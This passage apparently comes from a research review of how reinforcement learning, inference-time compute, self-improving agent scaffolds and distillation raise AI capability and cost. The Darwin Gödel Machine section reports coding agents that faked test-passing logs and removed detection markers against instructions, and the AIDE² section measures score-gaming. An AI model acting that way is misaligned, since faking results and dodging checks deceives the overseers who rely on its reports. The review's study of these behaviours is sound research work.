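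The loss came from 33 of the 1,060 problems, about 3%, which the base model solved at least once and ProRL's model never did. Without them, ProRL's model would have led at k = 128. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems like the second, the trained model usually repeated a single wrong answer. RL still improved the model's performance on most hard problems.

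Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, approached the question from the other end by asking what a gain at pass@1 consists of. Yang compared 20 RL-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each gain into three parts:

- finishing: the model answers before it runs out of tokens;
- reliability: the model is right more often when it does finish;
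- reach: the model solves problems that its starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem, and just five held up after more attempts or a close reading. Two of the five came from a later version of ProRL, trained for 3,000 steps. However, the strict definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes failed to finish, which Yang counts as changed behaviour. Those problems made up between a tenth and a third of the gain.

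### Rewards assigned at random

In another experiment from 2025, described in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a model's answers at random, and its scores still rose. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that random rewards added 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while correct rewards added 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

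One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

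Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards can improve a model because of the clipping limit in GRPO. With ε = 0.2, a step with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while a step with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Random updates could then favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen's mathematics models includes code-style reasoning. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains and argue that stronger models suffer less damage from random rewards.

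Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found them on synthetic problems. They trained copies of OLMo 2 saved at different stages. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards improved greatly, the best from 13.5% to 80%. The average gain across that set of 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so random rewards are no substitute for correct ones. But random rewards can't teach arithmetic, so the best runs must have drawn on something already in the model.

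Mao and colleagues also found two copies that scored 3.5% before RL, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Models with the same score before RL can therefore differ greatly in what RL can bring out. Since the jump came around the start of mid-training, a developer may be able to raise the score RL can reach without pretraining again from scratch.

Some of the improvement from RL is only in how the model formats its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored a small Qwen model both strictly, requiring the answer in the right format, and leniently, without that requirement. A short RL run raised the strict score from 5% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. Another 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30% to 41%, so longer training improved the model's reasoning too.

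### Problems on which every attempt fails

RL may stay close to the base model partly because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts include at least one success. At a 0.01% success rate, only about one group in 600 does. In line with this, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a base model's pass@k tends to predict its pass@k after RL.

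In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) overcame this obstacle by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. But the worked solutions came from outside the model, so a leading company with no stronger teacher to copy couldn't count on the same gain.

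A different training objective may also help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one for 1,000 steps. The resulting model solved every 2025 AIME problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained version could solve, plus three that neither could. Three problems is thin evidence, but the model solved them without training from a teacher.

The clearest case of RL teaching a new ability comes from an artificial task. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used puzzles in five grades of difficulty. Solving them one basic step at a time takes more space than the model has for its answer. The base model solved none of the puzzles in the two hardest grades in 1,024 attempts, but after RL it solved them reliably within 16. RL can evidently build a strategy that the base model almost never produces, at least when easier puzzles lead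 up to the hard ones.

### Tasks with many steps

Most of the evidence for a ceiling comes from questions that a model answers in a single turn. RL more often extends what a model can do when it works as an agent, taking many steps and reacting to what its tools return. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as k, the number of attempts per task, grew. This held for three RL algorithms and several small models, on tasks that included games and programming.

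*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested RL on both kinds of task, with 64 attempts per problem. In pure mathematics, the RL-trained model solved three problems that the base model didn't, and failed three that the base model solved. On questions that required looking up two things and comparing them, it gained five and lost one. *KARL* (2026) trained a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search for information, and the trained model did better with two attempts than the base model with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the base model catching up with more, since Yue's base models often needed tens or hundreds.

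Long tasks might differ because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a task has 40 steps, all of which must succeed, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole task less than once in a million attempts, so even pass@1,024 is practically zero. If RL raises each step to 95%, the agent completes the task 13% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the contrast is less extreme in practice. Still, RL in this example only made the agent more reliable at steps the base model could already do, and that was enough for it to complete a task the base model would not have completed in any realistic number of attempts.

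## How much of the gain is paid for each time the model answers?

RL makes models better partly by teaching them to write more. R1-Zero's score on AIME jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. A developer pays for a training run once, but the extra tokens use chip time and money whenever someone uses the model. Two models with the same score can therefore have very different running costs.

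### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use extra inference-time compute to reason at length or to make several separate attempts. Long reasoning lets the model build on what it has already written, but it has to generate the tokens one after another. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits no longer than for a single attempt, but no attempt benefits from the others.

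The gain from repeated attempts depends on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts. Ten independent attempts include at least one correct answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). A test suite that always tells correct programs from incorrect ones gets the full 89%, while picking an answer at random still gets 20%. A majority vote, which helped R1-Zero on AIME, needs no checker, but it works only if the correct answer is the most common one. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, extra votes make that answer more likely to win.

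### Why each further point costs more

On many tests, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in tokens then adds the same number of points, b. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collected several examples in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). A hundredfold increase in tokens commonly raised a score from about 20% to about 80%, although some models levelled off earlier or improved more slowly. That makes b about 30 points. For an imaginary model that scores 20% with 1,000 tokens, at a price of $10 per million tokens, the formula gives:

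| Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Cost per answer | Extra tokens for each added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 1 cent | – |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10 cents | 300 |
| 100,000 | 80% | $1 | 3,000 |

A simple explanation is that problems vary widely in difficulty. If 30 problems in 100 need between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and another 30 need between 10,000 and 100,000, each of these tenfold increases lets the model solve 30 more. Repeated attempts with a perfect selector work similarly, since a problem with a 10% success rate takes about ten attempts and one with a 1% rate takes about a hundred. Real tests may not spread their problems this evenly, and scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight line holds only over part of the range.

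### Better answers or longer ones?

Ord separated the gains of early reasoning models that came from better answers at the same length from those that came from writing more. He used Epoch AI's tests of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumed that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. He drew a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different token counts and measured how far below it the older model fell. That distance is the gain at equal length, and the rest comes from longer answers.

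| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest grade | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already analysed the same data in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) and found a roughly even split. They measured compute-equivalent gain instead of points, and they credited everything Claude 3.7 gained with extended thinking switched off to training. But Epoch AI noted that even in that mode, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Ord's method counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from length. That seems right for running costs, because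 tokens cost the same whether or not they count as "thinking".

Anthropic never confirmed that the two models share a base. But if Claude 3.7 had a better one, part of the gain at equal length would come from pretraining, so RL would account for even less of it. Nvidia's Ultra model, whose weights before and after RL are known to be related, shows a similar pattern. Switching reasoning on raised its GPQA Diamond score about twice as much as RL did.

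The split shows who pays for the improvement and when, but not what caused it, so it doesn't mean that RL contributed little. The older Claude had not learned to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, and training made the long answers worth paying for.

### How much training replaces longer reasoning

OpenAI launched o1 with two graphs of its AIME score, one against RL compute and the other against inference-time compute, each covering a hundredfold range. Ord read off a rise from about 33% to 66% for RL and from about 20% to 80% for inference. Since multiplying RL compute by a given factor raises the score about half as much as doing the same for inference, RL would need a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to 80%. The graph from o3's launch is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

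Multiplying RL compute by x gives about the same gain as multiplying tokens by √x, so ten times the RL compute replaces about three times the tokens. Ord checked this against o1 and o3. o3 had about ten times as much RL compute and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, but this is weaker support because Ord had to guess how much RL went into GPT-5.

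RL's shallow slope may be partly due to answers getting longer during training. R1-Zero's average answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If compute per step grows the same way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

Even at this rate, scaling up RL can be worthwhile while it uses much less compute than pretraining. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. Getting the same improvement from longer reasoning would triple the cost of every answer. This advantage ends once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, and Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point in late 2025. He concluded that most further gains from reasoning models would require many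 times more tokens per answer, with little increase in the models' underlying intelligence.

### Was the growth in tokens a one-off?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had objected to earlier statements of Ord's view, arguing that RL makes models much better with the same number of tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI had argued that the jump in tokens would happen only once and that later gains would come from more RL.

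Ord's own figures partly support them. On a curve that rises 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, needing a third of the tokens is equivalent to scoring about 14 points higher at the same length. That is more than the 4 to 9 points in the Claude comparison, so the second generation of reasoning models may have gained more at a fixed length than the first. It is uncertain how much of this came from RL, because a new release can also have a new base model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause. If larger base models are responsible, a developer who does no new pretraining can't count on that improvement.

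Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote the Epoch AI article, agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But he points out that RL also enables models to do tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any number of tokens. He also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on slopes read from a handful of points. In one small-scale study, a better RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would close the gap Ord found, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's algorithm left that much room for improvement.

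Some of the growth in tokens comes from models taking on bigger jobs, as Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He proposes comparing an AI system's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model does a $100 job for $2. If its successor does a $1,000 job for $20, it uses ten times the compute, but the cost is still 2% of the human price, and the trend can continue. If the successor needs $200 for that job, the cost rises to 20% of the human price, and a few more steps like that would make the AI more expensive than the person.

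Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with some exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the graphs in the article use made-up data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show how much progress of each kind there was.

### Prices in 2026

Denain's main reply to Ord was that running costs don't stay high. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4 to reason more briefly than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers can distil larger models into smaller, cheaper ones. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance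 falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range for leading models, but attributed much of the progress on advanced tests to models that cost more to run.

Later measurements show costs falling even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year. An o3 model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

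The decline looks smaller across the market as a whole. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token, adjusted for the models' capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The data don't establish any decline in the price per completed task. This doesn't refute the 13-fold figure. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and apply token counts measured in summer 2026 to earlier months. Roodman and Bye also look only for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

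So Ord was probably too pessimistic about how long any particular ability stays expensive. His argument is stronger for the newest abilities, which may need long reasoning when they first appear. An AI company would most want those abilities for its own research.

Falling prices also overstate how much a software feedback loop would gain. *The Price of Progress* attributes the price declines to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms. A loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not benefit from new hardware or thinner profit margins. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, though some of that gain may have come from the design of newer chips.

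### Competition for the same chips

In a feedback loop, the AI models that do the research run on the same chips that their experiments need. Suppose a company's models can generate 50 billion tokens a day, and a research task takes a million tokens and succeeds half the time. The company can attempt 50,000 tasks a day and complete 25,000. If the models reason ten times as long on each task and the success rate rises to 80%, the company can attempt only 5,000 tasks a day and complete 4,000.

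Now suppose that RL raises the success rate to 80% with no increase in tokens. The company then completes 40,000 tasks a day, 15,000 more than before. Even if the training run occupies all of the AI researchers' chips for ten days, preventing them from completing 250,000 tasks, the company makes up the loss in about 17 days. After that, the extra tasks are a net gain for as long as the company keeps the model.

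Longer reasoning adds proportionally less to the total computing when each task also requires a large experiment. If the experiment uses as much computing as 100 million tokens, reasoning ten times as long raises the total only from the equivalent of 101 million tokens to 110 million. The company then gets about 47% more successes from the same chips, because careful planning wastes fewer experiments. Experiments do seem to be a large expense in practice. Epoch AI reported in March 2026, using evidence from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, that final training runs make up a minority of spending on research computing.

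The more hardware each answer takes, the fewer AI agents can do research at once. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026), those chips have enough memory for 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents based on leading models. If every job needed ten parallel attempts, the agents could work on only 3 to 17 million jobs at a time. Research progress might fall by less than a factor of ten, because research is hard to divide among millions of workers and the last few million might add little.

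A company can also turn a running cost into a one-off cost. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between inference that serves outside users and inference used in training. In training, a model reasons at length once, and the developer trains the next version to give the resulting answers more directly. If that works repeatedly, abilities that require long reasoning in one round can require much less in the next.

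## How much do better scaffolds add, and can agents rewrite their own?

A coding agent's scaffold gives the model its prompt and tools. It may also shorten the history when it grows too long, run tests on a proposed change and choose among several attempts. A badly designed scaffold wastes a capable model's work. For example, if the only editing tool replaces whole files, the model has to rewrite a thousand-line file to correct one line.

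### One model in three scaffolds

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in three scaffolds on DeepSWE, the benchmark of long software tasks. One was mini-SWE-agent, a human-written scaffold of about 100 lines. The other two came from automated searches in which agents rewrote their own scaffolds. These are the percentages of tasks solved, on tasks that played no part in the searches:

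| Reasoning effort | mini-SWE-agent | Scaffold from an older search method | Scaffold from the Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

With the simple scaffold, raising reasoning effort from low to high added 14 points. The best evolved scaffold added 13 points at low effort but less than 3 at high effort, so a good scaffold and longer reasoning seem to fix many of the same failures. The two may also be closer in cost than the table suggests, because an effort setting doesn't limit how many times a scaffold calls the model.

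The test was probably small. The evolved scaffolds' scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the test may have had as few as 28 tasks. In that case, the difference between 75.0% and 82.1% is only two tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that improves its own code is much older than language models. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would help. Nobody knows how to prove that a new tool will help a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their first agent ran on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round of the search went as follows:

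1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score improves an agent's chances and a large number of children reduces them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents on SWE-bench Verified go on to 200.
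5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. A drop on the full benchmark is expected, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents.

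The improvements were ordinary engineering. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, which adds to the cost of every task. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent roughly matched the best open-source scaffold whose score the benchmark's team had reproduced. The search had started from a very basic agent and mostly caught up with human engineers. On Polyglot, its agent far outscored Aider, which was built by humans.

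Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without self-editing, with the original agent writing every change. The gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at writing further improvements. When they kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, one bad edit made later progress harder. The archive mattered because two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents.

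A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Some agents adapt much faster by changing their scaffolds during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Live-SWE-agent, which does this mainly by building itself new tools.

Agents can also cheat on tests. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which worked on the project, describes an agent that faked a log of passing tests it had never run, then later read the log and treated its change as tested. When the researchers rewarded agents for not making false claims of tool use, some agents removed the markers used to detect those claims, against explicit instructions.

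### Choosing which agents to build on

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself, because editing its own scaffold is a coding task. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025), depends on this assumption even more. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA tests its agents, makes the best one the editor, and has helper agents propose and write the next change.

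Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a finished search, they compared the score the search had used to judge it with the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin method and 0.44 for SICA, and on Polyglot it was 0.38 and 0.27, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because a score based on a few dozen tasks is an imprecise measure even of the agent's own coding ability.

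Their alternative judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

estimated potential = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

The Huxley-Gödel Machine tends to build on agents whose clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, has passed a larger share of tasks. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its children pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its children pass 26 of 40. A scores higher on its own, 60% to 45%, but its clade has passed only 22 of 60 tasks (37%), while B's has passed 35 of 60 (58%), so the system is more likely to build on B. The choice is partly random, which gives lineages with few results a chance. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so a weak new agent doesn't use up a whole set of tests.

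The clade estimate's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results were given more weight. Without that weighting, the correlation was 0.51 on SWE-bench, not far above SICA's 0.44, and 0.87 on Polyglot.

Wang and colleagues then gave all three methods the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 task attempts:

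| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley method solved only two more SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin method. Its time savings are more impressive, though some of them come from running edits and tests in parallel.

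In a larger search with 8,000 attempts across all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley method raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, after removing the tasks that appear in both. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting scaffold and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-built one. The gain over the starting scaffold was therefore about 5 points on new tasks, compared with about 8 on the tasks used in the search.

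The scaffold also worked with a stronger model. With GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, it scored 48.8% on the same unseen tasks, slightly above the 48.3% scored by the leaderboard's best entry, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. The two entries differ in both model and scaffold, so the comparison can't show how much the scaffold contributed.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Fixing software bugs is only a stand-in for AI research. In July 2026, Weco AI, which builds research agents, announced AIDE², a system that used tasks much closer to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

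AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash receives a program and a score to improve, and tries one change after another. In the outer loop, another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent began as a stripped-down version of AIDE, Weco's earlier research agent. Weco compared the results with its production agent, which took two years of human work.

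Each rewritten agent worked on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold design. It could see a public score as it worked, but the outer loop kept it only if its solutions beat the previous best on hidden data. Every agent had the same dollar budget for a given task, covering the model's tokens and running its programs, so no agent could win by spending more.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Weco then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, with spending caps of $5 to $15 per run on three of them and a cap of 100 steps on FML-Bench:

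| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests, percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (research code, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecasting skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

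The final agent beat its starting point on every test, which is good evidence that the loop found real improvements. The evidence that it beat the production agent, the product of two years of human work, is weaker. The two agents tied on FML-Bench, and the gap between them on MLE-Bench is about the size of the measurement error. On ALE-Bench, the production agent was easy to beat because it had scored slightly below even the stripped-down starting agent. The weather result is striking but comes from three runs on a single task.

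Many of the changes saved money. The starting agent put its whole history into most prompts, while the final agent used a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run and left more of the budget for further attempts. The final agent also rotated among five strategies instead of always building on its best solution so far. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which changes mattered, though one new rule for choosing the final answer never changed the choice.

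The scaffold's value varied widely by task. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. Part of the difference came from a defect that cut short 48 of the starting scaffold's 300 runs across three models when the history outgrew the model's limit. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5.

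Weco looked for score-gaming on a separate kind of task, writing fast low-level code for AI chips. The agents could see how fast their code ran in isolation, and the researchers then put it into real training programs. They counted a case as gaming if the code crashed or kept less than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. The last two figures differ by only three of 38 cases, and the measure also counts code that wasn't written to game the score but works badly in a larger program.

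The hidden scores exposed some misleading gains during the search. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the previous best on the public score. The outer agent also found that one task's scoring script crashed on every test if a single test failed, and it patched the inner agent to prevent this. The patch was a legitimate repair, but it could have raised the hidden score without making the agent a better researcher, which is another reason to rely on the four outside benchmarks.

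AIDE² has not shown that its improved agents are better at making the next one. For all eight days, the outer agent used Weco's human-built production scaffold. Weco then tried the agent from step 47 in that role, giving it and the production agent three 50-step runs each. The new agent's final scores averaged 0.780 and the production agent's averaged 0.782. The new agent got near its final score in about 20 steps, while the production agent took about 40, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to call either one better. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's account of the July announcement, quotes Weco's conclusion: "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system."

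### Changing the test along with the agent

The Darwin and Huxley methods and AIDE² all select agents with a fixed test. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) gives this as a reason such searches stall, because once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish, a better agent will not score higher. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Cambridge researchers developed with colleagues at Nvidia and elsewhere, therefore improves the evaluator too.

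For coding, the evaluator is an AI reviewer that grades each proposed change to a program, in addition to the benchmark's ordinary tests. The search runs in phases, each with one fixed reviewer. During a phase, it also develops rival reviewers and checks them against code changes already known to be good or bad. If a rival does better at the end of the phase, it replaces the current reviewer, and the search discards every score that depended on the old one. The check against known answers prevents coders and reviewers from merely learning to agree with each other.

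Iacob and colleagues compared this with a version of the Huxley method whose evaluator stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, the two searches did about equally well for the same number of tokens until the fixed-evaluator search stopped improving. The Red Queen search kept improving and produced the scaffold that scored 82.1% at low effort. On Polyglot the difference was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%.

The method also works where no automatic test exists, but the results are harder to trust. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the scientific papers by a Red Queen writer and 21.8% of those by a fixed-evaluator writer after searches of similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search. AI reviewers can also favour AI writing. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In mathematics, the best Red Queen agent's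 proofs earned 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the grader produced by the search, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

### Why the searches level off

Zhang and colleagues expected the frozen model to limit what their search could achieve. A scaffold can stop a model from wasting good work, and the first few fixes to it may help a lot. After that, a larger share of the remaining failures are on tasks the model gets wrong even with good tools and several attempts.

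Several results fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra's score in the Red Queen scaffold stopped rising at 85.7%, with no gain from medium to high effort. When the agent from step 47 ran AIDE²'s outer loop, the average score hardly changed in the last 30 of 50 steps. The Huxley method needed 8,000 task attempts to add 8 points to the score of a starting agent that already solved more than half of SWE-bench Verified.

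But a search can also stall well below the model's limit. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen search found a better scaffold for the same frozen model after the fixed-evaluator search had stopped improving, so the model's limit can't have stopped the first search. Noisy scores are another likely cause of stalling. If an agent solves half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so an edit worth 2 points is hard to distinguish from noise. Cutting the error to 1 point would take 2,500 task attempts for every new agent. AIDE² had a similar problem. Its accepted rewrites added about 0.011 each on average, while Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs.

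The published searches are too short to show the model's own limit. The Darwin search produced 80 new agents, and the main AIDE² run produced 99. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

Training the model can add to the gains from a better scaffold. *Frontis-MA1*, a 2026 report on a model trained for machine-learning engineering, measures the two effects separately on the NatureBench Lite benchmark. With the original model, a better scaffold raised the share of tasks on which the system matched the best known result from 20% to 50%. Using the trained model in the same scaffold raised the share to 70%.

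## What do synthetic data and distillation add?

A better scaffold or a longer chain of reasoning improves a system's answers without changing the model's weights. Distillation can move part of that improvement into the weights. More often, developers use it to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one. Either way, a model generates the training data, so distillation is one use of synthetic data. Developers also use models to rewrite existing documents into a form that other models learn from more easily.

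### Three forms of distillation

The simplest form of distillation is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher model's finished answers as the student's training examples. It requires only the text of those answers, so a developer can distil a competitor's model even if it can reach that model only through a paid service.

The teacher also assigns probabilities to the tokens it didn't write, and a student can learn from those too. Suppose a teacher continuing a proof gives "so" a probability of 55%, "therefore" 40% and "however" almost nothing. The finished answer contains only one of these words, while the probabilities show that two of them are nearly interchangeable and the other is wrong. A common measure of the mismatch at each position is

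D = Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) )

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training reduces D, which reaches zero only if the two agree completely.

A student that sees only its teacher's text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation therefore has the student write the answers and the teacher score them. In the version tested by Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, each token gets the score

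A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.9, the score is about +1.1. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, but a teacher's scores can show which step went wrong in a failed attempt.

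Companies distill models in different ways. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from its teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while the makers of MiMo-V2-Flash combined teacher scores with ordinary RL rewards.

### Copying R1 compared with reinforcement learning

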